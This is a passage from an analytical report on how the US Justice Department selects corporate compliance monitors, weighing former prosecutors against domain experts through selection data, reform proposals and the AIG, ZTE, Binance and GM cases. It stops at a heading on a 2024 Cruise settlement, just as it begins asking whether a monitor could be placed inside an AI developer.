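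All of these counts also cover only the named monitor, while a team does most of the work. Bloomberg Law reported that monitors can hire dozens of lawyers and other professionals. One company told the GAO that 20 to 30 lawyers were billing it every day. According to *White Collar*, an article from the law firm Crowell, monitors are typically former prosecutors who bring in consultants for industry knowledge, which raises the cost.

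A former prosecutor who hires six engineers therefore looks the same in the data as one who hires six junior lawyers. The GAO's career statistics leave out the four monitors that were consulting or technical firms, because the auditors could not classify them. The statistics therefore miss some of the monitors most likely to have technical knowledge. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of who is on the monitors' teams.

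### No agreed measure of success

Better data on monitors' careers would not be enough to show whether former prosecutors get better results, because it is also unclear what counts as a good result. In *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Todd Haugh, a professor at Indiana University's business school, and Hui Chen, the Justice Department's first compliance expert, wrote that there are no consistent measures of whether a monitor has succeeded. They proposed that monitors test how employees behave at the start, make a change, and then test again.

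Zimmer illustrates the difficulty. Haugh and Chen point out that a few years after Ashcroft's monitorship, the company had another monitorship for bribing foreign officials, and then one more after it broke the terms of that settlement. This suggests that the worldwide compliance program Ashcroft cited to Congress as evidence of success was not working very well, though it does not prove that he failed, since his job was to stop illegal payments to American surgeons.

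In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Hui Chen on Corporate Compliance and Remaking Corporate Monitorships*, Chen described two other monitorships from her time at the Department, without naming the companies. In one, the monitor had never worked on a monitorship and hired an estates lawyer. They treated both the company and the prosecutors as enemies, and secretly recorded their meetings at the Department. This is one extreme case, but it gives some support to the idea that experience helps.

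In the other case, Chen and the prosecutor both thought the company had failed to reform, but the monitor thought it was fine. When they asked him how he could pass a company with so many problems, he smiled and repeated that it was fine. The Department let the monitorship end as a success because the prosecutor had no agreed standard to take to a judge.

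## Do the criteria favour former prosecutors, or does the process?

Most monitors have been former prosecutors, although the written criteria contain no explicit preference for them. Galeotti's six factors include neither a law degree nor time at the Department, and a good engineer or accountant could do well on all six. The criteria may still favour former prosecutors indirectly, or the advantage may come from the people who draw up the list of candidates and choose from it.

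### What the criteria reward

Past experience as a monitor counts in a candidate's favour, which tends to preserve former prosecutors' advantage. In a 2023 policy, the Justice Department's Consumer Protection Branch went further and made past work as "the relevant monitor type" a separate factor. The branch also asks for "relevant subject-matter experience", a phrase that does not appear in the Criminal Division's factors.

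Some people are appointed as monitors more than once. Joseph Warin of the law firm Gibson Dunn monitored the oil company Statoil and then the tobacco merchant Alliance One, and also advised the monitor at Siemens, according to Warin, Diamant and Root (2011). But repeat appointments can't be the main reason so many monitors are former prosecutors. Of the 57 monitors that Gallo and colleagues studied, 41 were former prosecutors and 14 had been monitors before. Even if all 14 repeat monitors were former prosecutors, so were 27 of the 43 first-time monitors, or 63 percent.

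The factor on expertise in the "particular area(s) at issue" may help lawyers in general, since in a bribery case the obvious reading of "area" is bribery law. But the monitor's main task is to judge a compliance program and report on it to prosecutors, which favours people who know compliance, and many former prosecutors don't. Kathleen Hamann, who helped interview candidates when she worked in the Department's foreign bribery unit, said she looked for experience with both bribery compliance and the company's industry. She thought some companies believed the Department wanted former prosecutors "even without compliance experience". Her comments appear in *DOJ Records Offer Window into Lucrative World of FCPA Monitorships* (Tokar, 2018); the FCPA is the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against bribing foreign officials. If she was right, some companies guessed wrongly about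 what prosecutors wanted.

The independence rules are harder on specialists than on lawyers. If the company being monitored makes pumps, a pump engineer who has never worked there has probably worked for a competitor, and the company will not want her reading its designs and customer lists. That leaves mostly retired people, academics and consultants. Law firms have conflicts of interest too, but there are far more law firms than pump makers. Nobody seems to have counted how many specialists the rules exclude. The rules may help explain why so few engineers become monitors, but they don't explain why former prosecutors are chosen so much more often than accountants or other lawyers.

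### How a name gets onto the list

A company that expects to settle usually starts looking for a monitor months before the case becomes public. It quietly approaches and interviews people its defence lawyers know, Bloomberg Law reported. An outsider who learns of the monitorship from the Department's press release has only the 20 business days the company is given to submit its list of candidates, which may already be full.

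Monitors describe the search in much the same way. Charles Duross supervised 17 monitorships at the Department before he became the monitor of Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company, in 2017. He told Bloomberg Law that the search involved "a lot of luck and networking". Ronald Machen, a former US Attorney who monitored the hospital company Tenet, suggested following the news of large investigations and contacting the company's lawyers when a settlement looks close. Kwame Manley, a former federal prosecutor who monitored a Panasonic subsidiary, disagreed that it was about who you know and said it depends on what a candidate can offer. Both accounts could be true if candidates need connections to be considered but are then chosen for their ability.

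The defence lawyers in these cases have often worked for the Department. One anonymous monitor told Corporate Crime Reporter that letting companies nominate monitors "ensures that the monitor comes from the boys club", because the Department's former lawyers at Washington firms recommend each other. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Independence and Transparency of Corporate Monitors* records that Shirah Neiman, a former prosecutor, made the same complaint to a panel of lawyers in about 2013. She suggested that the new process had moved any cronyism from the Department to its alumni.

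Warin, who was on the panel, called the charge insulting to the Department and said that candidates face interviews and requests for written answers. As a repeat monitor, he had an interest in saying so, but John Buretta, then chief of staff of the Criminal Division, also described long interviews and frequent rejections. Interviews can weed out weak candidates, but the Department can't use them to find good ones whom no defence lawyer thought to call.

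Dan Ray's two appointments suggest that the 2008 reforms may have given companies' lawyers more influence. Ray is a forensic accountant and former FBI agent. In 2005 the company's board members interviewed him and sent his name to the Department, which approved him without an interview, according to the Daily Journal. The 2012 process was more careful, but the company's in-house and outside lawyers vetted him before they put him on a list. He then flew to Washington for interviews with the Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

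The Criminal Division's conflict rules also have a gap, because the certificate of independence in Galeotti's memorandum does not cover the company's outside lawyers. A candidate who shared an office at the Department with the company's defence lawyer for ten years can sign it honestly. The US Attorneys' and Antitrust Division's policies both cover outside lawyers hired for the case.

### The lists that Dylan Tokar obtained

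Dylan Tokar, a reporter for the trade publication Just Anti-Corruption, tried to get some of the companies' unpublished lists under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, with exceptions for privacy and other interests. In April 2015 he requested the selection papers of fifteen companies that had settled foreign bribery cases, including Avon, Daimler and Alcatel-Lucent. He said in a sworn statement that he wanted to see how the Department was applying its own memoranda (Tokar (2017), in *Declaration of Dylan Tokar*).

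A Department lawyer warned Tokar that exemptions would probably cover many of the papers he had requested, so he narrowed his request to the names of the candidates, their firms and the members of the Standing Committee. The Department asked the companies for their views. Fourteen of the fifteen objected, while Avon was willing to release its list. Tokar sued in December 2016, and six weeks later the Department gave him a table with the losing candidates' names blacked out.

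In March 2018, in *Tokar v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the Department to release the names of losing candidates. He accepted that this might embarrass them, but gave more weight to the public's interest in how the Department chooses monitors. Tokar had argued that without those names nobody could tell whether a company had stacked its list. He cited Deutsche Bank, which he said had once offered a judge three candidates, two of them so weak that only the third was a real choice.

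The records listed 29 candidates based in the United States. All were men, and 19 were former government officials. Tokar wrote that many had been prosecutors but gave no exact number.

About two-thirds of the candidates were former officials before prosecutors had interviewed anyone. If the Department had chosen among them at random, about two-thirds of the monitors would have been former officials too, which is close to the share of former prosecutors among monitors in the published counts. This does not prove that prosecutors were neutral, because the counts cover other kinds of case and not every former official was a prosecutor. If only half of the candidates had been prosecutors, for example, a 72 percent share among the monitors would suggest that the Department preferred them.

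Prosecutors also had some choice. If companies had spread the ten candidates who were not former officials at random across lists of three, only about a quarter of the lists would have consisted entirely of former officials. But the alternative on a list may have been another defence lawyer rather than someone who knew the industry.

The best evidence that personal networks shape the lists is that they were all male, though no criterion mentions sex. If women had been just 10 percent of the qualified candidates, chance alone would produce 29 men and no women about one time in 20. If they had been 25 percent, it would do so about one time in 4,000. The law firm Jones Day looked up past monitors' colleagues and found that almost every monitor's firm had a woman or a person of colour with similar expertise. Jones Day's *Diversity In Monitorship Selection* (2021) traced the problem mainly to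 the companies' lists. The firm was also promoting its own lawyers for these jobs, and its survey was informal, but the calculation does not depend on it. If lawyers overlook qualified women in their own firms, they could easily overlook qualified engineers at other firms too.

Only three of the 48 monitors in foreign bribery cases from 2004 to mid-2018 were women. Jones Day found that once settlements began to include the diversity wording, three of the next six monitors in Fraud Section cases were women. This is weak evidence that the wording caused the change, because six is a very small number, Tokar's reporting had also drawn attention to the problem, and about half of the later settlements only banned unlawful discrimination. Still, companies seem to propose the kind of person they think prosecutors want. If so, prosecutors could get more domain experts by asking for them clearly.

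Tokar never learned why prosecutors had chosen one candidate over another. In December 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the Department withhold the prosecutors' memoranda to the Standing Committee and some of the committee's records, which Tokar had not contested. The case ended in May 2020 with a settlement over his legal fees, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Reporters Committee reaches settlement with Justice Department after 5-year FOIA battle*.

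### Do prosecutors prefer their own?

In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Dylan Tokar on FCPA Corporate Monitors*, Tokar says that when reporters ask why so many monitors are former prosecutors, the Department replies that the companies pick the candidates.

The history gives this answer some support. Khanna and Dickinson (2007), in *The Corporate Monitor*, thought it "not a stretch" to say that the government agency in effect chose the monitor. Of the 13 monitors whose careers they could trace, the vast majority were former judges, prosecutors or SEC lawyers. After 2008 companies took over the nominations, and former prosecutors still got most of the jobs. If favouritism by officials had been the main cause, former prosecutors' share should have fallen noticeably.

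Gil Soffer, another lawyer on the 2013 panel, thought that any fair process would give a similar result. He said companies want someone with a good reputation in government and experience of complicated investigations, which tends to mean a former government lawyer. This fits the GAO's finding that several companies had wanted Department experience. But a company would also nominate a former prosecutor if it expected prosecutors to reject an unfamiliar candidate, whatever it wanted for itself.

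The only evidence of what prosecutors do when a list is unsuitable is anecdotal, and it mostly counts against favouritism. Dan Newcomb of the law firm Shearman & Sterling told the panel about a client whose general counsel proposed three former law school classmates. They were distinguished lawyers but not "technocrats in the subject matter", and the Department put in a technocrat instead. Buretta said that many of the committee's recent choices had never worked for the Department, and some came from consulting or forensic firms or knew a particular industry, such as healthcare. He gave no figures, and he was defending his own division. Tokar's lists contain little sign of this change, but they cover only foreign bribery.

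### What former prosecutors offer

Former prosecutors know how to get information out of people who don't want to give it. After a judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired with publishers to fix the price of e-books, the court appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to monitor the company's antitrust training and compliance. Apple at first refused him interviews with top executives, and its lawyers tried to have him removed. The Daily Journal reported that he complained to the judge, eventually met the chief executive, Tim Cook, and later described a more constructive relationship, though Apple was still limiting his access. This was a civil case, and the monitor had a judge's support. A publishing expert might not have known how to deal with hostile lawyers, despite knowing the market better.

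The company also benefits if prosecutors trust the monitor, because a favourable report then carries more weight with them. But prosecutors may check a trusted former colleague's work less carefully.

Most former prosecutors are also independent of the industry, which gives them an advantage over an engineer who may want to work in it again, but they may be less independent of the company's defence lawyers.

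The usual answer to complaints about monitors' technical knowledge is that a lawyer can hire specialists. This is often sensible, provided the lawyer knows which specialists to hire and can tell when they are wrong. But a specialist can also lead and hire lawyers. Ray, the accountant, led his 2012 monitorship and used a law firm for the legal questions, and the Department accepted him. A monitor's team needs legal and investigative skill, but it does not have to come from the leader.

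These are often good reasons to choose a former prosecutor, but they don't justify companies leaving other qualified people off their lists.

### Should a judge choose?

Garrett wants a federal judge to select and supervise the monitor, with advice from both sides. He expects this to be simpler and fairer, and to produce stronger monitoring.

A judge can reject the proposed candidates. In 2016 a federal judge in New York rejected all three put forward by the government and a company, two of them underqualified, and appointed his own monitor. One was a full-time law student, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. This is probably the Deutsche Bank case that Tokar cited, although in Tokar's account the judge had to take the third candidate.

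The public might also learn more if courts selected monitors. When a reporter sought the reports of a monitor at the insurer AIG, an appeals court refused, partly because no court had selected or supervised him. Parts of the reports by Bromwich, Apple's court-appointed monitor, are public.

One legal objection to letting judges choose monitors is that, as Khanna and Dickinson point out, a DPA monitor's authority comes from the settlement, not from the courts' centuries-old power to appoint outside experts. The two sides could deal with this by agreeing in a DPA or plea agreement to let the judge choose, but this would not work for an NPA, which has no judge. The more serious objection is that judges are lawyers too and may choose the same people. The court in the Apple case, for example, picked a former Department official. Letting a judge choose would do more to address secrecy and stacked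 lists than to widen the field of candidates, unless the judge also invited applications.

### Limits on former prosecutors

In 2009 a House subcommittee considered the Transparency and Integrity in Corporate Monitoring Act. It would have barred former US Attorneys for two years, and their assistants for one, from working on monitorships from cases they had handled. Anthony Barkow, who ran a criminal law centre at New York University, testified in favour. Existing law stops former officials from lobbying the government on someone else's behalf about their old cases, but a monitor represents neither side, so probably isn't covered.

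Barkow wanted a permanent ban that also covered the Criminal Division and the Department's top officials. He had searched public documents and found no monitor who had previously worked on the same case, and he did not claim that the ban would stop a common abuse.

On that evidence, the bill would have changed almost nothing about who becomes a monitor. It would not have excluded even Ashcroft, because he had been Attorney General rather than a US Attorney. Barkow replied that the ban would protect public trust with very little downside, since thousands of other former prosecutors would remain eligible. That is a fair argument for a narrow ban, but for the same reason such a ban would do little to help domain experts become monitors.

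A ban on all former prosecutors would change the results, but Soffer's objection that it would exclude capable people is a strong one. Barkow did not want a ban either. He thought accountants, former compliance officers and people with business experience might be better "in many situations", which is an argument for considering a wider range of people. Congress did not pass the bill, and by late 2014 the Daily Journal reported that efforts to reform these settlements had made no progress.

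### Advertising the job

Tokar told Corporate Crime Reporter that some government agencies post monitor vacancies on a website. The Criminal Division could do the same on the day it announces a settlement. Applicants could write to the company, which would still draw up the list of candidates. Prosecutors would receive copies of the applications and could ask why the company had left a strong candidate off the list.

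A two-week advertisement would fit within the company's 20 of the 60 business days that the process already allows. It might attract unsuitable people, but reading their applications would be little work when a monitorship may cost millions of dollars. Some companies would probably advertise and then nominate the people they already had in mind, but the applications would still show who else was available, which none of the present data do.

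### A standing list of vetted candidates

The Department could instead keep its own list of approved monitors, sorted by field, so that prosecutors would no longer depend on the company's lawyers for names. Khanna and Dickinson found that some agencies had given companies such lists before 2008. Neiman said that federal prosecutors in Manhattan, where she used to work, considered between three and twelve names and could choose someone the company had not proposed.

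Warin objected that a company has to work with its monitor for up to three years and should have some say in the choice. It could still have a say by choosing from the list or by giving reasons against a name. A bigger danger is that the list fills up with the same former prosecutors and leaves no room for newcomers. The Department could reduce this risk by taking applications all year, making every entry expire after a few years and having people outside the Department assess the technical candidates. It would still have to check for conflicts of interest in each case. In a very small field, nobody on the list might be free to serve, so a list would work better alongside advertising than as a replacement for it.

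### Criteria or process?

The process favours former prosecutors much more than the criteria do. Defence lawyers look for candidates among people they know and propose those they expect prosecutors to accept. The criteria allow this because they are vague enough for a company to satisfy without naming anyone who knows the industry. It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the lawyers' networks and how much from their guesses about what prosecutors want. The Department's recommendation memoranda might help separate the two, but they are still secret.

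## Who has been chosen when the problem was technical, and how did it go?

Most of the evidence on technical cases comes from a few famous companies. At the insurer AIG, the overseer had to understand complex financial transactions. The case at ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment, concerned export controls on electronics. The one at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance concerned software for catching illegal payments, and the one at General Motors concerned a problem with a car part. Lawyers led most of this work, but at Binance the Department chose a firm of forensic accountants, who specialise in tracing money and testing records. The cases give some reasons to want technical knowledge in a monitor, but they also suggest that a monitor's instructions and powers matter at least as much.

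Some of these overseers had other titles, such as "independent consultant", and some answered to a regulator or a judge rather than to prosecutors. Their work was similar enough to a monitor's for a useful comparison.

### AIG

In 2004 the SEC accused AIG of securities violations. AIG settled without admitting or denying them, through a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and can enforce. According to Courthouse News, the decree required AIG to hire an independent consultant whom the government would select.

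The Justice Department and the SEC picked James Cole, a Washington lawyer, to monitor AIG. He had spent 13 years at the Department, where he prosecuted corrupt officials and became deputy chief of the section that handles such cases. In private practice, he had helped write rules on keeping documents for Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Cole gave this account of his career at a hearing printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nomination of James Michael Cole, Nominee to Be Deputy Attorney General* (2011). The account includes no work on derivatives, the type of contract that later ruined AIG.

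In 2008 AIG came close to bankruptcy and needed a $182.5 billion bailout, which it has since repaid. The trouble came from its Financial Products unit, whose transactions Cole had reviewed. AIG had paid his law firm about $20 million, according to the Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors* (2014). Cole missed the financial disaster, but his mandate was too narrow to blame that simply on a poor understanding of finance.

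Cole's first task was to review about five years of transactions, from January 2000 to the settlement, and find out whether AIG had helped its clients "cook their books". Suppose a bank had $50 million of bad loans. AIG might set up a separate company to take them over, while the bank quietly promised to cover that company's losses. The loans would disappear from the bank's accounts, but the bank would still lose the money if the borrowers didn't pay. Cole would have to read the contracts, work out who really carried the risk, and decide whether the deal was meant to mislead investors.

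The contracts behind the collapse were credit default swaps, in which one side pays a regular fee and the other promises to pay out if a certain debt goes bad. Suppose AIG earned $1 million a year for insuring $500 million of mortgage debt. If it recorded the contract honestly, the contract would pass Cole's first test. But AIG could still be ruined if it sold many such contracts and the debts all went bad at once. The Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group that was very critical of Cole, conceded that he was not monitoring the risk-taking in the unit.

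The defence is weaker for his second appointment, in February 2006, which covered AIG's future financial reporting, regulatory compliance and corporate governance. *Grassley Questions Justice Department Nominee about Actions with AIG*, from Senator Grassley's office, describes a document, apparently part of Cole's work, that recommended a committee to review derivative contracts. Credit default swaps are derivatives, so Cole may have come close to finding the problem. But the document was about best practice in following the SEC's rules, and a committee set up for that purpose could have approved every swap. Someone who had traded swaps might also have asked how much AIG would owe in a bad year.

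Cole's critics also questioned his independence. Senator Jeff Sessions mentioned whistleblowers' claims that Cole had let AIG's executives revise his reports to the SEC. A monitor can have a legitimate reason to share drafts. Dan Ray, the accountant who was twice a monitor, told the Daily Journal that he showed his to the company so that it could correct factual errors. It would be much worse if AIG had softened Cole's conclusions. Senators who had read some of the confidential reports wrote, in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2011), that the reports revealed "a level of deference to AIG management" that was surprising in an independent monitor. Cole said that the company had resisted some of his efforts and that he had insisted on tough measures.

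The same senators objected that Cole suspended his compliance review of Financial Products after the bailout. He acknowledged scaling back the work until AIG's future was clear, and said it later resumed. The decision may have been a mistake, but it came after AIG's collapse and can't have caused it.

Outsiders can't settle the argument, because a court order keeps Cole's reports confidential. They also can't see which specialists he used. Judge Janice Rogers Brown pointed out another weakness in the arrangement in the appeals court's opinion refusing to release the reports. The decree did not directly require anything from the consultant. It described the work AIG would hire him to do, so AIG had presumably complied once it hired him on those terms, whether or not he produced the reports (Brown (2013), in *SEC v. American International Group*).

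None of this hurt Cole's career. He became Deputy Attorney General, and so took charge of the office that approves every monitor.

The AIG case therefore suggests that someone has to understand the business before anyone writes the monitor's mandate. It is poor evidence that a former prosecutor can't monitor a complicated financial company. The prosecutors and regulators who drafted AIG's mandate in 2004 were worried about the fraud they had just found. A derivatives expert with the same instructions might have noticed the larger danger, but would have had to go beyond the mandate to pursue it, and companies object strongly when monitors do that. Ray said he took care not to expand his inquiries.

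The hip implant maker DePuy, one of the companies in the Zimmer case, had a similar gap. Its monitor, Debra Yang, was appointed because of payments to surgeons, and her job was to check the consulting contracts. Thousands of patients later sued over the design of one of DePuy's hip implants, and in 2014 a judge ordered Yang to give evidence before the first trial. The jury found for the company.

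### ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese company, agreed in March 2017 to plead guilty to breaking US export controls by sending American technology to Iran. It paid nearly $900 million. The plea agreement called for a monitor, and the company and the Department had already agreed on who it should be.

Checking a company's exports takes technical as well as legal knowledge. A foreign-made product generally needs an American licence to go to Iran if controlled American parts make up more than 10 percent of its value. Suppose ZTE sells a network switch for $1,000 that contains $120 of controlled American chips. The chips are 12 percent of the value, so the switch needs a licence. If ZTE replaces a $30 chip with a Korean one at the same price, the American share falls to 9 percent and the switch may not need one. Wrongly labelling the $30 chip as uncontrolled would lower the share by the same amount. To tell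 an honest redesign from a false label, the monitor's team needs someone who knows what the chip does.

Judge Ed Kinkeade, who had to approve the plea, rejected the agreed monitor and selected James Stanton, a former Texas state judge. Kinkeade also removed the Department's role in reviewing the monitor's work plan, as Monahan, Snyder and colleagues (2017) explained in a note for clients. Stanton was a "judicial adjunct" under the rule that lets federal courts appoint special masters, outsiders who help a judge with a particular case.

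VOA described Stanton as a lawyer who had handled personal injury cases, among others. That is a normal background for a special master, though not an obvious preparation for classifying telecoms equipment. Courts have used special masters since the sixteenth century, and most have traditionally been private lawyers, law professors or retired judges, according to Barkow, Barofsky and Perrelli (2019) in *The Guide to Monitorships*. A judge who follows that tradition will tend to look for good judgment and no ties to either side. Stanton may well have had both, but these qualities don't help much in deciding whether a chip needs a licence.

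In 2018 the Commerce Department, which administers most export controls, banned American companies from supplying ZTE. To have the ban lifted, ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow in case of future violations, and replaced its board and senior managers. It also accepted a second overseer for ten years, whom Commerce called a "special compliance coordinator" to avoid confusion with Stanton.

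The ban came about a year after Kinkeade picked Stanton, so it is weak evidence of how well he was doing the job. The second appointment is better evidence, because Commerce could have relied on Stanton's work instead. But Stanton answered to the judge, while the new coordinator's team, according to his law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, would answer to Commerce's own Bureau of Industry and Security. Commerce probably wanted someone it could direct, and may also have wanted more expertise.

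In the ZTE case, the Commerce Department seems to have looked for technical expertise on the team rather than in its leader. The Secretary of Commerce chose Roscoe Howard, a former US Attorney for Washington, D.C. The announcement (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018) listed his other posts as a federal prosecutor, including two periods in independent counsel's offices. In one, he led the trial team in the case against a former Secretary of Agriculture. The announcement also said that Howard would have a staff of at least six, paid for by ZTE, with at least one expert in export controls.

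One expert is a low minimum for a company that sells thousands of products worldwide, but the Criminal Division's selection factors don't guarantee even one. The ten-year term also gives a lawyer more reason to learn the subject. It is nearly four times as long as the average monitorship in the study by Gallo and colleagues, and under its original terms it runs until 2028.

### Binance

Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking US laws on money laundering and sanctions, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. For years it had knowingly served American customers without the necessary licence. It had also handled transactions for terrorist groups and for people in sanctioned countries such as Iran. Like ZTE, it ended up with two overseers.

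| | Justice Department's monitor | Treasury's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Forensic Risk Alliance, a consultancy | Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm |
| Leader | Frances McLeod | Sharon Cohen Levin |
| Term | Three years | Five years |
| Reports to | The Justice Department | The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network |

The terms come from a letter that Democratic members of Congress Casten and Meeks (2026) and eight colleagues sent to both monitors and the two departments. The monitorships started in 2024, so the first should run into 2027 and the second into 2029.

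A conflict of interest may have partly influenced the Department's choice. According to the cryptocurrency website Bitcompare, Sullivan & Cromwell had been expected to get the Department's contract, but its earlier work for FTX, a rival exchange that had collapsed, raised concerns. If that is right, large law firms can have awkward ties to an industry too. The Treasury still chose the firm for its own monitorship.

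The work at Binance suits a forensic firm. The exchange relies on software to spot suspicious transfers among millions of ordinary ones, and the monitor has to find out whether it works. Suppose the team tests the software on 10,000 old transfers known to have reached sanctioned groups. If it flags 9,400, the team must work out what the other 600 have in common. Perhaps the senders passed the money through two other accounts first, and the software checked only one. McLeod and three colleagues wrote a chapter on this kind of testing for *The Guide to Monitorships*, five years before she started at Binance. A lawyer could order the same test but would need help designing it and judging whether 94 percent is a good score.

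The GAO's 2009 count of monitors already included four technical or consulting firms. Prosecutors later picked a consulting firm for Binance, one of the Department's largest corporate cases, without any change to the written criteria.

By February 2025 Binance was reportedly urging the new administration to remove its monitors or narrow their work. The Department paused its monitorships that year as part of an informal review, Reuters reported. In September prosecutors were discussing whether to let Binance drop the Department's monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025). President Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, in October.

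Fortune (2026) reported in February that Binance had fired internal investigators who had found potential sanctions violations, and that at least four senior compliance staff had left within three months. According to later reports, the suspicious transfers totaled $1.7 billion and went from accounts tied to Chinese clients to digital wallets linked to Iran-backed groups, while both monitors were supposed to be in place. A former Justice Department lawyer who had led sanctions cases told Fortune it was "rather shocking" that this could happen under a monitorship. Binance replied that it had not fired anyone for reporting possible violations, and that its own review had found no evidence that it broke sanctions law.

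If the reports are accurate, Binance's own staff had the technical skill to find the transfers. They traced them and warned their superiors, but the company was reportedly slow to act. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) complained, for example, that Binance took at least five months to drop the vendor Blessed Trust after a warning about its role in terrorist financing. Better software or a more expert monitor would not necessarily have changed this, but a monitor who could make the company act, or quickly get prosecutors to do so, might have.

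The monitors may have lacked that power. Casten and Meeks cited reports that Binance had blocked many of Sullivan & Cromwell's earlier requests for information. They asked the firm when it had first learned about the transfers, and whether it was now getting the information it needed. It is unclear whether Forensic Risk Alliance had the same problem.

Neither monitor had said anything in public by April, when Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the two departments for an update (Weiss (2026), in *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors*). Monitors are normally silent in public, so this doesn't mean that they missed anything. They report to the government, and either could have told officials about the Iranian transfers long before the newspapers described them.

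In May the Treasury asked Binance for records and employee interviews, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). Binance said it was committed to cooperating with "the independent monitor". In September news outlets reported that the Criminal Division and the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan were investigating whether Binance had broken sanctions on Iran by failing to stop certain trades. A spokesman told Gizmodo that the company had a "zero-tolerance policy" on sanctions violations (McKay, *Feds Reportedly Investigating Crypto Titan Binance Over Iran Sanctions*, 2026).

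The Department is also reviewing whether Binance has kept to the 2023 settlement. Tysen Duva, who heads the Criminal Division, confirmed in October that the inquiries were continuing but did not say that Binance had broken the agreement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The summary also reports that nobody at the company faces charges over the matter. Another report of slow action came on 1 December, about an executive whom federal drug-trafficking investigations had flagged. Binance eventually dismissed him and gave its findings to the Department, according to International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026).

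It is not entirely clear whether Forensic Risk Alliance is still monitoring Binance. *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) reported in late September that the exchange was still under a court-ordered monitor. That suggests the 2025 talks did not end the Department's monitorship, since that was the one that came with the guilty plea. But the article does not name the monitor, and Binance did not name it in May either.

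### Lawyers, judges and specialist firms

At General Motors, a lawyer oversaw an engineering problem. Ignition switches in some of its cars could slip out of position on the road, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The monitor after the company's criminal settlement was Bart Schwartz, a former chief of the Criminal Division in the Manhattan US Attorney's office. Jeffrey Taylor, who served as GM's chief compliance officer, was a former US Attorney. Either man could ask why a warning about a switch had not reached senior managers, but both would have needed engineers to tell them whether the switch was dangerous.

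Schwartz also shows why it is hard to sort monitors into lawyers and specialists. He is a former prosecutor who works at a consultancy, Guidepost Solutions, so he belongs with the lawyers if monitors are classified by career, but with Forensic Risk Alliance if they are classified by type of firm.

| Case | Leader's background | Who chose | Whom the leader answered to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Former federal prosecutor | Justice Department and SEC | Justice Department, SEC and a committee at AIG |
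| ZTE, criminal case | Former state judge | A federal judge | The judge |
| ZTE, export settlement | Former US Attorney | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce Department |
| Binance, criminal case | Forensic consultant | Justice Department | Justice Department |
| Binance, Treasury settlement | Partner in a law firm | Treasury | Treasury |

In the three settlements in the table that involved a specialised regulator, the overseer was still a lawyer. The SEC helped to choose Cole, Commerce chose Howard, and the Treasury chose Levin's firm. Perhaps these agencies felt they could judge the technical questions themselves and wanted an investigator to bring them the facts. That would be reasonable, but prosecutors would find it harder to do the same because they have fewer specialists of their own. This may be one reason why the Justice Department picked the forensic firm at Binance.

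The circle of candidates also looks small. When the Senate considered Cole's nomination in 2010, Howard sent the committee a letter about it. So did a group of former Department leaders that included Ashcroft, Morford and Terwilliger, who all appear earlier in the history of monitors. Such letters aren't improper, but they fit the complaint that monitors tend to know each other.

The judge's choice at ZTE is the hardest to justify on technical grounds. Kinkeade made the monitor more independent of the company and the Department, but he replaced someone both had accepted and excluded the Department from reviewing the work plan. That gave prosecutors less opportunity to object if the plan overlooked an important group of products. A judge could avoid this problem by asking Commerce to comment on the candidates and the plan.

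Howard's arrangement, a lawyer with a guaranteed expert, is easy to copy and probably better than leaving the team entirely to the leader. Its weakness is that the expert works for the lawyer. If the expert thinks a product is illegal and the lawyer isn't convinced, the government may never hear about the disagreement. A specialist firm is less likely to have that problem, but its leaders may have less experience with executives who refuse to hand over documents. But the reports of blocked requests at Binance concern the law firm, so legal experience evidently doesn't guarantee access either.

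Access depends more on what the company stands to lose. A company may ignore the problems an expert monitor describes if the monitor has little leverage. Kathleen Boozang, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told the Daily Journal that prosecutors' leverage varies by industry, because only some companies risk losing a licence or government contracts. ZTE had just learned that Commerce could cut off its American suppliers, and it had $400 million in escrow. If Binance breaks the terms of its monitorship, the Treasury can demand a suspended penalty of $150 million, about 3.5 percent of what the company agreed to pay in 2023, although the Department could seek further penalties of its own.

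These cases are not enough to tell whether specialists get better results than lawyers. Only one of the five arrangements in the table had a specialist in charge, and it is still unclear how well that one worked. Even a clear result would be weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that specialist firms fail in 30 percent of monitorships or in 50 percent, the rate assumed for lawyers. One failure by a specialist firm should lower that person's probability that specialists are better from 50 percent to about 38 percent, and one success should raise it to about 58 percent.

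The companies also differ in almost every other way that matters, including their size, their crimes, their regulators and the administration in office. Boeing might have been a useful comparison from aviation, but the Department dropped its requirement for an independent monitor there in 2025. And the best-known cases are likely to be the ones that went badly. AIG's consultant became famous because the company collapsed, and Binance's monitors made the news when reporters found the Iranian transfers. If a monitor's engineers found a dangerous fault at some other company and the company fixed it, the only record might be a confidential report.

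## Would current policy put a monitor inside an AI developer?

Current policy allows prosecutors to put a monitor inside an AI developer (a company that trains and releases the most capable general-purpose models), and the 2025 test would sometimes favor doing so. In practice, the Department would probably accept something less than a monitor. It does not appear to have settled a criminal case with any AI developer over its models. The closest precedent is its 2024 settlement with the robotaxi company Cruise, which did not require a monitor.

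### The Cruise settlement

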